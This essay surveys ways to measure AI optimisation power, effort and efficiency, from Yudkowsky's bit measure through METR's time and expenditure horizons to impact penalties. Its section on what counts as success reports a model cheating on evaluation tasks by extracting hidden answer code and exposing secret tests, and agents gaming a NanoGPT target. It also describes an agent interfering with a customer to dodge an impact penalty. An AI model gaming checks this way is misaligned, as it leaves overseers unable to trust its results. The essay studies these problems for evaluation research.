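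A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons side by side. One brings about the best possible world and the other produces a taco. Both are equally hard to press, but a measure based on outcomes scores them very differently, and the size of the gap depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a random press of one of the two buttons, the best world scores one bit and the taco scores zero. If the baseline is a world without the buttons, the best world might score hundreds of bits.

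The same commenter noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the score can largely reflect where the agent is. A better default distribution could account for this, but choosing one means working out what makes some tasks harder than others, which the commenter considered nearly all of the original problem.

### How defenders reply

Yudkowsky answered that he wasn't measuring effort. He distinguished the difficulty of a problem, which is the mental effort it seems to take, from the optimization power used to solve it and from intelligence, which is how efficiently the solver uses time, memory and other resources. Difficulty depends on who is searching, as in his reply about hills and peaks. A far better programmer might find a program like Deep Blue trivial to write, but the program would play chess just as well. People also regulate their heartbeat without finding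 it difficult, though their brains and genes work at it continuously. By these definitions, exhaustive search can have great optimization power and very little intelligence.

Legg replied that Yudkowsky had proposed the number as a way to quantify the power of a *mind*, yet a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get very high scores. Yudkowsky said he would call something an optimization process only if it reached the same goal on different occasions, under different conditions and from different starting points. This test excludes an algorithm that always sets its coordinates to zero, because it would fail if the target moved. But it allows an algorithm that always moves uphill, which is nearly as simple, so Legg's objection largely stands.

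Another commenter suggested converting hard spaces into easy ones before comparing the sizes of their targets. Legg pointed out that anyone can do this by listing the points in order of desirability, which puts the best one first. But making that list requires solving the problem already.

Stuart Armstrong, who started the 2012 discussion, argued that the outcome measure already includes limits on time and memory. An AI that someone will smash within a year gains nothing from an exhaustive search that takes longer, so it scores zero. Tyler conceded that his objection was "largely ineffectual", though he thought resource limits usually depended at least partly on the agent. He added that someone still has to specify the limits, because otherwise ten minutes and ten years of the same search get different scores. For example, at one try per second, ten minutes of searching opens a lock with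 a random code 6% of the time and scores 0.8 bits on average. An hour averages 4.8 bits, and three hours always opens the lock and scores 13.3 bits.

Armstrong answered that the score belongs to a particular system, including its code, hardware and available power, rather than to an abstract algorithm. This distinguishes the two agents when the limits are tight. If the lock allows three tries, as a bank card does, only the agent with the note is likely to open it. If it allows 10,000, the agents tie again. Armstrong's answer also doesn't distinguish the subtraction problem from the logic problem, because any system that solves either one in time gets its 100 bits. To see the difference, an evaluator would have to give both problems to many systems and compare how often they fail.

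In his reply to Legg, Yudkowsky also suggested how effort might enter the baseline. People looking for their keys start with the places where the keys are most likely to be or where it is easiest to look. This search order works like a probability distribution that gives the most weight to the places they try first. Obvious solutions are the ones with high probability under this distribution.

### Paying to depart from habit

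Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, developed a theory of agents that can't afford to work out the best action every time. Researchers call such agents boundedly rational. The agent starts with a prior policy, the one it would follow if it did no thinking. It can move to a different policy, but it pays in proportion to the divergence between the two. It chooses the policy that maximizes

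expected utility − *c* × D(policy ‖ prior policy)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence in bits, weighted by the new policy's probabilities, and *c* is the price of one bit in units of utility.

To solve this, the agent multiplies each action's prior probability by two raised to the power of its utility divided by *c*, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose there are four actions, one worth 3 and the others worth nothing, and the prior policy picks each equally often. If the penalty *c* is 1 per bit of effort, the good action gets eight times the weight of any other, so the agent picks it 73% of the time. Its average utility is 2.18 and its effort penalty is 0.72, for a net score of 1.46. Always picking the good action would give a utility of 3 but a penalty of 2, for a net score of 1. Following the prior policy would give 0.75 with no penalty. If *c* rises to 3, the agent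 picks the good action only 40% of the time, and if *c* falls to 0.5, it does so 96% of the time.

*Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks* (2016) expresses the same trade-off as a constraint. The agent maximizes expected utility while keeping its policy's divergence from the prior below a limit, and that limit determines how much weight divergence gets in the trade-off. An agent with no resources keeps its prior policy, and one with unlimited resources always picks the best action.

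Divergence can serve as a measure of the effort of deciding because an agent must process information to shift probability toward particular actions, and has nothing to work out if it does what it would have done anyway. Ortega and Braun treat the agent as a physical machine that changes state when it computes, and derive the formula from axioms using mathematics from statistical physics. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) uses the fact that divergence adds up over the stages of a decision. For example, picking one of eight equally likely actions takes three bits, whether the agent does it in one step or first picks one of four pairs (two bits) and then one action from the pair (one bit).

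Counting the same effort for every bit matches real computation when each unit of work halves the remaining options, as yes-or-no questions about sets of codes would. With a real lock, an agent that draws codes at random from a uniform prior until one works needs 10,000 draws on average, and every extra bit doubles that number. Counting constant effort per bit then greatly understates the work that hard problems take.

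The divergence also fails to match effort when two computations turn the same prior into the same choice with different amounts of work. In both the addition problem and the logic problem, the agent starts with 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely answers and ends with one, so the divergence is 100 bits. For both agents at the lock, the divergence is 13.3 bits when they choose the right code. When each action leads to one outcome and the agent always takes the single best action, the divergence equals Yudkowsky's optimization power with the prior policy as the baseline. It is therefore open to the same objection that led critics to look at effort.

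Ortega and Braun's earlier paper, *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), left the relation between divergence and computing time or memory to future work. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) describes the divergence as the effort needed to acquire information. This description fits an agent that has to find the note, but not one that already has all the information and must compute with it.

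The 2019 paper treats divergence as one of many possible cost functions. It finds that as this kind of agent gets more resources, its uncertainty about what to do falls according to all of them. Divergence may therefore rank such agents correctly by the resources they used but be wrong about how much more one used than another.

### Knowledge in place of search

Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter, in *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, include both thinking time and prior knowledge in their measure of difficulty. For each program that solves a problem, they add the program's length in bits to the base-two logarithm of its running time, and the smallest total is the problem's difficulty. The program must also print a proof that its answer is right, since otherwise a program that just printed the answer would make most problems look easy.

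One example is the task of finding the number between −1 and 1 that makes 3*x*² + *x* as large as possible, to a precision of 0.001. An exhaustive search checks about 2,000 points, which contributes about 11 bits of running time. A ten-line proof using school calculus shows that the answer is 1.

Alpcan and colleagues add program length to the logarithm of search time because one can replace the other. Writing a typical answer into the program takes about as many bits as the logarithm of the time needed to search for it. In the lock example, writing the code into the agent's instructions takes 13.3 bits and saves up to 10,000 tries, whose logarithm is also 13.3. If the evaluator counts those instructions as part of the agent, an agent given the code and one that has to search score about the same. Measuring only from the start of the run counts the search but leaves out the instructions and,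 for a language model, everything it learned in training.

This definition measures the problem rather than the agent, because it uses the best of all possible programs. Finding that program for a realistic task may be harder than the task. The definition still shows why a low reading is ambiguous, since the agent may have had an easy problem or its developers may have done the work of finding the answer earlier.

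### Wasted and hidden effort

A skilled agent needs less effort than a clumsy one to get the same result, so it scores lower on a pure effort measure. Exhaustive search gets the top score on this measure too, because it is slow. Yudkowsky recalls a senior AI researcher suggesting that we quantify a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that we should regard lines of code as spent, not produced. Yudkowsky would instead measure intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used.

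Effort can also achieve nothing. A coding agent that runs the same failing test two hundred times uses many steps and leaves the program unchanged.

Measuring an agent's own effort can miss work done by its tools. If an agent asks another company's model for a plan, for example, its own token count barely rises. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether to count rented servers, search engines and helper models as part of the agent. A commenter in the 2008 thread raised the same issue by imagining two identical computers locked underground on the moon, only one of which has enough energy to get out. The commenter asked whether the energy should count as part of the optimizer, since leaving it out would make the two equally powerful.

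### Ability that agents don't use

Effort readings are also hard to interpret because agents don't always use the ability they have. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested this by comparing what a model achieved with what it could have achieved. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

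(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose random choices would produce a 15 cm tower, the model is capable of building a 17 cm tower, and it builds a 16 cm one. Its score is 0.5. A model with poor abilities that does its best scores 1.

In one task, the model was given three, four or five simulated blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure each one as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10% of the height. That is 0.9 cm for a 9 cm block, while five such blocks, ordered by height, differ from one to the next by only about 0.8 cm on average. If the model measures each block once, it will therefore often rank them in the wrong order, but averaging nine measurements cuts the typical error for a 9 cm block to 0.3 cm.

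To find out what each model was capable of, Everitt and colleagues asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by someone who made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

In tests of eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, most models fell short of a full score. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead with a suboptimal tower. The greater length of the larger tasks didn't explain the drop.

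The score differed from task success. In a task where the environment sometimes replaced the model's action with a random one, no model performed perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high. GPT-4o was excellent at building a requested tower when that was its only job, but did no better than the other models when building was the last part of a longer task, so its score was lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the researchers told it to "really go for it", but still fell well short of its estimated ability.

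Simple counts of effort agreed fairly well with the full score. The median number of measurements that models took of a single block ranked them in nearly the same order. So did their persistence in rebuilding a tower that kept falling, except for the Gemini models. The *average* number of measurements was much less informative, because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, and a count of steps can't distinguish that from persistence.

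An evaluator who sees a model take one measurement per block can't conclude that it is unable to take ten and use them well. The opposite mistake is also possible. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of goal-directed behavior, so it starts with standard capability tests. Telling the two apart requires a known goal, a random baseline and separate tests of ability, which makes it much less convenient than counting tokens.

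Everitt and colleagues tested only small block-building tasks and models from early 2025. They left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies. Their method also assumes that models try harder on short subtasks than on long tasks, and it measures only how strongly models pursue the goal in the prompt. If developers have also trained a model to keep its answers short and finish promptly, it may stop after one measurement for that reason.

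## How much result a unit of effort buys

People who favor a combined measure judge an agent by how much it achieves with the resources it uses. The simplest version is Yudkowsky's ratio of optimization power to resources used.

He had natural selection in mind. It has produced butterflies, which engineers can't yet build, so an outcome score might rank it above any engineer. But it needed billions of years and millions of species to produce them. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), a follow-up essay, he writes that human engineers with the same 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would make far better products than biology has.

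### Problems with the ratio

Dividing by resources requires choosing a resource. Richard Kennaway, commenting under MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), a repost of the 2008 essay, suggested time, which would turn the score into bits per second. But he noted that bits per second rise with clock speed, and that a desk calculator doesn't become intelligent when it runs a billion times faster.

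Counting operations instead of seconds still leaves out everything else an agent uses up. A commenter under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* proposed that something is a resource only if it could serve several goals and using it for one makes it unavailable for the others. Which resources to count then depends on the goal. A sales agent that emails 10,000 customers uses few tokens, but it uses up the customers' patience, which the company needs for later sales. If an agent runs all night on a server nobody else could have used, it uses up no resources in this sense, however many operations it performs.

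The commenter also concluded that efficiency matters only for intermediate goals, because someone pursuing an ultimate goal has nothing else to save resources for. This doesn't rule out using the ratio for agents at work, since a company that sends an agent to book a flight has other uses for its money.

Dividing by effort can also worsen the old problem that an easy task with a tiny target scores highly. Another commenter gave the example of writing out ten million identical bits. Only two strings qualify, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits, and a few lines of code produce one almost instantly. Dividing that score by so little effort gives a very high ratio, though composing a song of the same length would be much harder.

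Yudkowsky conceded that the ratio was naive. He compared a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion operations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion, but he suspected that the second was much better designed. The economist Robin Hanson had told him to use a production function instead, which describes how a system's output on a task varies with each of its inputs, and so how much output an extra unit of an input adds. Yudkowsky replied that this also divides output by resources, only at the margin. He added that the inputs and outputs of thinking are hard to count in any common unit, since the thousand memories that go into an essay are not interchangeable the way barrels of oil are.

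He was willing to accept a partial ordering, in which one agent ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. In the lock example, the agent with the note ranks above the one that counts upward. But if one agent gets 40 bits for $1 and another gets 45 bits for $10, nobody knows which would do better with equal budgets, so they are unranked.

### What blind search earns

To compare agents with different budgets, an evaluator needs to know how fast results normally rise with effort. One reference is blind search, which draws outcomes at random from the default distribution and keeps the best one. If the ranking is fine enough that no two draws tie, a single draw has a one in two chance of scoring at least one bit, a one in four chance of at least two, and so on. Its average score is 1 / ln 2, or about 1.44 bits.

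These scores have a convenient property. A draw that has already reached ten bits has the same chance of reaching eleven as a fresh draw has of reaching one. To find the average score of the best of 1,000 draws, imagine slowly raising a bar and removing each draw when the bar passes its score. With 1,000 draws left, the first one drops out after 1.44 / 1,000 bits on average. The next drops out after a further 1.44 / 999 bits, and the last draw standing gets a full 1.44 bits beyond the one before it. For *n* draws, the best therefore scores on average

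(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) / ln 2 bits.

The sum in parentheses is the *n*-th harmonic number.

| Draws | Average score of the best (bits) | Bits per draw | Divergence from a single draw (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 0.42 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 0.075 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.8 | 0.011 | 8.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.8 | 0.00002 | 18.5 |

After the first few draws, each doubling of the number of draws adds about one bit, so the number of bits per draw falls sharply. By this ratio, a searcher that stops after one draw is more than 130 times as efficient as one that makes 1,000 draws by the same method.

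A fairer comparison is with the average result of blind search over the same number of tries. If each operation in Yudkowsky's example counts as one try, blind search averages 40.7 bits from a trillion operations and 41.7 from two trillion. The mind that got 40 bits did no better than chance, while the one that got 80 beat chance by 38 bits. This comparison also deals with Kennaway's calculator, since making a blind searcher a billion times faster adds only about 30 bits to its score.

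Each bit of distance from the line corresponds to a doubling of tries. An agent that averages 14.8 bits from 1,000 tries does as well as blind search would with 16,000.

Luck and ties can both lead an evaluator to misread the line. The best of 1,000 blind draws has a standard deviation of about 1.9 bits and reaches 15 bits or more about 3% of the time, so a single run above the line is weak evidence of skill. Ties can only lower the blind-search average. The lock, for example, has only two ranks, and 1,000 random guesses open it about one time in ten, which averages 1.3 bits instead of 10.8. An agent whose long-run average is above the line is therefore searching better than chance. An agent below the line may still be doing well if the ranking is coarse, so the evaluator has to work out the blind-search average for that task.

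The last column shows how far the whole distribution of results moves. Keeping the best of *n* draws makes no outcome more than *n* times as likely as before, so the divergence can't exceed log₂ *n*, which is 9.97 bits for 1,000 draws. Most outcomes gain less than that, and the exact figure is

ln *n* − (*n* − 1) / *n*

in nats, units based on the natural logarithm, each worth 1.44 bits. For 1,000 draws this gives 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits, and ties can again only reduce it. In the theory of bounded rationality, where agents pay for each bit of departure from a prior policy, the price of best-of-*n* search therefore grows by only about one bit each time the number of draws doubles.

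### Agents against their own repeated attempts

For a language model, uniformly random guesses are a very weak reference. A stronger one is the best of many independent answers from the same model, where each draw is one attempt by the model. An agent can instead use its budget to read feedback, revise its work and change its approach. These steps are worthwhile only if the agent does better than independent attempts with the same budget.

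Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, tested this on 216 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. They chose problems published after the models' release so that the models couldn't have seen them in training. For each problem, a model could spend up to $2 in one of three ways: writing independent solutions one after another, working as a single agent with a terminal for running and debugging code, or working as three separate agents with a third of the money each. A problem counted as solved if Codeforces accepted any of the solutions.

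Independent attempts solved more problems than either kind of agent at every budget, for every model and at all three levels of difficulty. They also did better when Dong and Shigida counted calls to the model instead of dollars, so the higher price of an agent's calls doesn't explain the gap. Dong and Shigida used another model to look for weaknesses in the failed agent runs. The most common, at 19.3%, was settling on an algorithm too slow for the problem, and in 7.4% the agent kept making small changes to an approach that couldn't work. A fresh attempt might start with a different approach.

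Dong and Shigida also derived a measure of efficiency for problems like these, where an attempt either succeeds or fails and anyone can check which. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all of *k* independent attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The logarithm of that probability falls by the same amount with every attempt, so the method to repeat is the one with the highest

−ln(1 − *p*) / *c*

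where *c* is the cost of one attempt. Unlike bits per draw, this rate stays the same however often the method runs.

Suppose a single answer costs 5 cents and is right 10% of the time, while an agent run costs $1 and succeeds 95% of the time. The single answer scores 2.1 per dollar and the agent 3.0. With $2 to spend, forty answers include a right one 98.5% of the time, and at least one of two agent runs succeeds 99.75% of the time, which matches the ranking by score. But the ranking reverses for someone who stops at the first success and wants to spend as little as possible on average, because a right answer then costs an average of 50 cents with single answers and $1.05 with the agent. Even with one problem and one currency, the more efficient method depends on whether the user wants the best chance of success on a fixed budget or the lowest average cost.

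These results have a narrow scope. Dong and Shigida tested only one agent framework, SWE-agent, and say that one built for contests might do better. Contest problems also need no exploration, because the full statement fits in the prompt. Finding a bug in a large codebase requires exploration, so independent attempts without tools would fail every time.

A much longer contest allows a comparison with people. In 2022 the contest site AtCoder gave entrants two weeks to write a program that scores points by drawing rectangles on a grid of dots. Nobody knows the best possible score, so there is no point at which an entrant has succeeded, and raw points are hard to interpret because a small gain near the top can be harder than a large one near the bottom. Win rates avoid this problem. If two sides make *a* and *b* independent attempts from the same distribution, each attempt is equally likely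 to be the best, so the first side wins with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*). Making twice as many attempts as the other side gives odds of two to one, which is worth about 120 points on the Elo scale used in chess. With repeated sampling, Elo therefore rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effort, as bits do with blind search.

Two agent systems, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, each made five 24-hour runs at the AtCoder task. Like the contestants, they could submit programs, see the scores and revise. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens. The agents' scores rose quickly for a few hours and then leveled off. By the end of the day, they were gaining less than they would have from more independent attempts of their own. The top ten and top fifty contestants started more slowly but kept improving for days, faster than they would have through repeated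 independent attempts, and finished far ahead of the agents.

These results come from one contest, with five runs per agent. The human groups include only top finishers, which makes steady late improvement look more typical of human programmers than it is. The agents had one day and the contestants had two weeks, though the flattening suggests that a second day wouldn't have helped the agents much.

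More effort can also fail to help within a single attempt. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service, at a cost of about $40,000. In 21 of 36 comparisons that changed only how much the model reasoned before answering, more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy. The abstract describes this as reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. The models date from 2025, and the "high" setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of much larger amounts. Across models, those that used more tokens tended to be more accurate on six of the nine benchmarks.

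The Leaderboard also shows how much the choice of unit of effort matters. Claude Opus 4.1 was among the models with the best accuracy for their token use on three of eight benchmarks, but among the best for their cost on only one, because its tokens were expensive. The price of o3 has fallen by 80% since its release, so the same model now produces five times the results per dollar. The harness made a large difference too. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and harness cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

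### Prices in human work

Both lines of work so far compare an agent with a random process. Evaluators also compare agents with people, which lets them express results in a unit that readers understand. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is best known for measuring a model's time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. METR's current collection has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026).

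The time horizon measures a model's results in terms of human effort. It doesn't include how long the model took or how much it cost to run. METR gives models enough tokens for their success rate to level off, which works only if it does level off. The time horizon also assumes that human time is a good measure of how hard tasks are for AI systems. Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by re-analyzing 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people about 30 minutes were hardly any harder for the AI systems than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

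In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure that counts spending by both people and agents. It compares how much a person and an agent can each improve some number with the same budget, as that budget grows. Agents tend to be ahead at small budgets and then level off, while people keep improving. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the person catches up with the agent.

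METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips. Contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. To estimate how much work this took, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their improvements, which together took 142 hours and sped up training by 9.8%. It also had a language model estimate the hours behind every accepted change, then raised those estimates because they were lower than the hours the contributors reported. METR arrived at about 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

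METR then gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each to improve a version from March 2026 that trained in 85.56 seconds. Experiments on graphics chips made up 70% to 90% of most runs' cost. The curves overstated progress at first because training times vary a little from run to run, and an agent that keeps the fastest of many timings will seem to improve even when its changes do nothing. For example, if a typical timing error is 0.2 seconds, the fastest of 100 equally good versions will look about half a second faster than it is. METR therefore reran each claimed improvement more than 40 times. The reruns showed no progress by GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models' horizons ranged from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, having made training about 1.5% faster. All of these are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of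 human work that METR estimates went into the whole project.

Running an agent ten times doesn't produce ten times the gain, even if the agent beats a person at $1,000. According to METR, this is because an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, and once it has found them, further runs add little. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants in its run, mostly different settings of the same few options. The project's maintainer described the agents' changes as mostly "fiddling with knobs". People's contributions more often changed the design of the model or the system in ways that would also help elsewhere.

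The horizons depend heavily on the price of human work, which METR knows only roughly:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the price from $1,000 to $2,500 multiplies Opus 4.8's horizon by more than 27 and changes which model comes first. The $14,400 figure is larger than any run's budget, so it is an extrapolation. METR argues that the relative standing of models is more reliable than the dollar amounts, but the table provides little evidence for this because it has only two models and their order reverses once.

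A large expenditure horizon can also overstate what an agent is worth. Suppose people need $2,500 for each 1% gain, while an agent gains 1% for its first $500 but reaches only 1.2% after spending $3,000. The curves cross at $3,000, but a sensible lab would switch to a person after the first $500. The agent would then have saved it $2,000, because a person would have needed $2,500 to gain the same 1%. METR calls this the cost saving and considers it closer to the agent's economic value, but harder to estimate. The cost saving also leaves out people who work with an agent's help, who may do better than either alone.

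METR later set out the alternatives in a note on the returns to spending. If an agent's score levels off early, the score alone is enough. If it keeps rising, evaluators can report the score at a fixed budget, the cost of reaching a fixed score, or the rate at which the score rises. Commonly, the score rises by either a fixed number of points or a fixed percentage each time spending doubles. The note cites evidence that newer models improve mainly by completing tasks that older ones couldn't complete at any price, and less by completing the same tasks more cheaply. The cost of reaching a fixed score doesn't capture most of that progress.

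Agents may also come to beat people at every budget, in which case the curves never cross and the expenditure horizon has no finite value. The note suggests comparing how much a person and an agent would each have to spend to reach the same score, which still works.

### What counts as success

To measure efficiency, evaluators need a result to compare with the effort, but they sometimes disagree with the automatic scorer about what the result was. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time horizon tasks and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR counts as cheating any exploitation of bugs in the test environment or use of a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that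 revealed what the secret tests checked.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Leaving out the attempts with cheating isn't neutral, because it removes all the data on several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a model this capable. The rate of cheating also depends on the wording of the instructions, and METR can count only the cheating it detects. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of tasks that leading models can complete has doubled about every four months. At that pace, the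 difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is about a year and a half of progress.

Whether cheating counts as success depends on whose preference ordering the evaluator uses. If outcomes are ranked by test score, an agent that steals the answer has optimized very well. But the people who wrote the test wanted working software, and the score is only a measurable proxy for that. Efficiency measures can be more vulnerable to cheating than plain outcome scores, because stealing an answer often takes less effort than working it out.

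The same problem came up in milder form on NanoGPT. One of METR's agents stopped training as soon as the model reached the target accuracy, and another froze part of the network just before the target. Both changes reduced the measured time, but the maintainer would have rejected them as too closely fitted to the exact target. He judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's measured speedup was worth adopting, and about half of GPT-5.5's. METR's headline horizons don't account for his judgment, so they include some speedup that the project wouldn't want.

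Tasks with no automatic scorer are harder still. In November 2026 METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update includes longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

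In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to grade them, and that this makes agents look better than they are at messier work. He cites OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of agents. In that data, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The data come from work that people chose to give to an agent, and those choices change as people learn what agents can do. But they cover results that someone at the company wanted, which a time horizon measured on test tasks may not.

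## Choosing a baseline: what impact-measure research found

Blind search and human work are convenient baselines because an evaluator can observe them, unlike the default distribution. One commenter considered finding that distribution "the entire problem".

Another commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that people who try to avoid a baseline end up using one anyway and calling it objective. Counting outcomes, for example, amounts to using a baseline in which every outcome is equally likely.

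### Forgetting the agent

Sometimes an experiment can supply the baseline. One reply in the same discussion describes a robot that tidies a room. If its owner thinks the room would have had a one in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, a tidy room scores 11 bits. If the owner lowers that estimate to one in a million, the same tidy room scores about 20 bits. Anyone who distrusts such estimates can set up the same messy room repeatedly and record what happens with and without the robot, though checking a one in 2,048 chance would take thousands of repetitions. A company can't test its agent this way over a past year, because it can't repeat the year without the agent.

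Without an experiment, the evaluator has to imagine what would happen if the agent were absent. Abram Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, shows why this is awkward, using Yudkowsky's example of a friend who drives a visitor to the airport. Suppose the trip has five intersections with three choices at each, and 9 of the 243 possible routes lead to the airport. Arriving scores 4.8 bits compared with a driver who turns at random. But the visitor trusts the friend to get there whichever turns they take, so under the visitor's real beliefs arriving is almost certain and scores about zero.

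To get the 4.8 bits, the visitor has to forget that the friend is a capable driver heading for the airport, but keep their other beliefs about the roads, the traffic and the car. Demski thinks people can do this in many cases but doubts there is a general method. He suspects any such method would need an "agency detector" to draw a boundary around the agent before removing it. On his view, we can use the outcome measure to check a suspected agent after the fact, but not to find one.

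The visitor could leave the friend out of the baseline by imagining a random driver in the friend's seat, or by imagining that the friend never offered a lift. In the second case the visitor would have taken a taxi and arrived anyway, so the friend's score is close to zero.

In a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, Daniel Herrmann suggests that the difficulty shrinks when the observer doesn't know whether there is an agent. Someone who comes home to a tidy room, unsure whether the cleaner has been, already has an opinion about how likely a tidy room is if the cleaner hasn't, and that opinion is the default distribution. Herrmann leans toward this solution but doesn't think it defines an optimizing system.

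A commenter defended the baseline to Demski by pointing out that we judge a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would do in the same situation. They also proposed comparing an agent's trajectory with the average over all possible trajectories. That average includes the agent's own trajectory, but it includes so many others that the agent's barely affects it. The commenter acknowledged that someone still has to choose how much weight each trajectory gets.

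Demski's own definition uses the observer's actual beliefs, so she doesn't have to forget anything. Alice regards Bob as optimizing for a goal if, supposing she had that goal, learning his choice would lead her to make the same one. For example, if Bob has seen how a coin landed and Alice hasn't, she would bet the way he bets. The definition gives a yes or no instead of a number of bits. It can also miss real agents. A strong chess player wouldn't copy a weaker player's moves, though the weaker player is trying to win too. Demski's answer is to judge from the point of view of someone with less time, memory or data. The evaluator then has to decide how much knowledge to take away, which is again a choice of baseline.

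### Running an impact measure in reverse

Researchers who want to keep an agent's impact small also have to choose a baseline, because they can't penalize a change without saying what the world would otherwise look like. In *how to measure optimisation power* (2012), Stuart Armstrong suggested that the metrics he had proposed for reducing an AI's impact could be "used in reverse" to measure large deviations from the status quo.

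A reversed impact measure still needs a baseline and a measure of distance, but it has no preference ordering. It would therefore give an enormous score to an asteroid, which another person in the 2012 discussion compared with powerful optimizers.

An impact penalty also requires a safe baseline, because it draws the agent toward that baseline. An optimization score only describes what the agent did, so its baseline can be disastrous, as long as that is what would really have happened.

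Garrabrant's score, the least disturbance that would have done as well, connects the two. Suppose that by default a vase survives 10% of the time and a nearby lamp breaks 10% of the time. An agent saves the vase 90% of the time but also breaks the lamp 90% of the time, and the two events are independent. Each change diverges from the default by about 2.5 bits, so the total disturbance is about 5.1 bits. If the user cares only about the vase, Garrabrant's score is about 2.5 bits, and the rest of the disturbance is wasted, because the agent could have saved the vase equally often while leaving the lamp's chance of breaking at 10%.

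Ideally, a penalty would apply only to the waste. But separating the waste from the rest requires the user's ranking of outcomes, and researchers turned to impact measures because such rankings tend to leave things out. They therefore penalize the whole disturbance and rely on the reward to outweigh the part that the task needs. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind give the agent, at every step,

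reward − β × distance(current state, baseline state)

where β is the weight of the penalty. Both making an omelette and walking through a vase on the way across a room are irreversible. With a suitable β, the reward for an omelette exceeds the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through the vase don't make up for the penalty for breaking it.

### The starting state as baseline

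The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it and two others in small simulated worlds with a conveyor belt. In one world, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for taking it off. The vase is intact at the start, so the starting-state baseline causes no problem here.

Now suppose a customer is waiting at the end of the belt to take the vase home, and the agent has an unrelated job across the room. Once the customer leaves with the vase, the agent can't restore the starting state. It can avoid the resulting penalty by grabbing the vase before the customer gets it. Researchers call this interference. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated it with a dish of sushi and a hungry diner in place of the vase and the customer.

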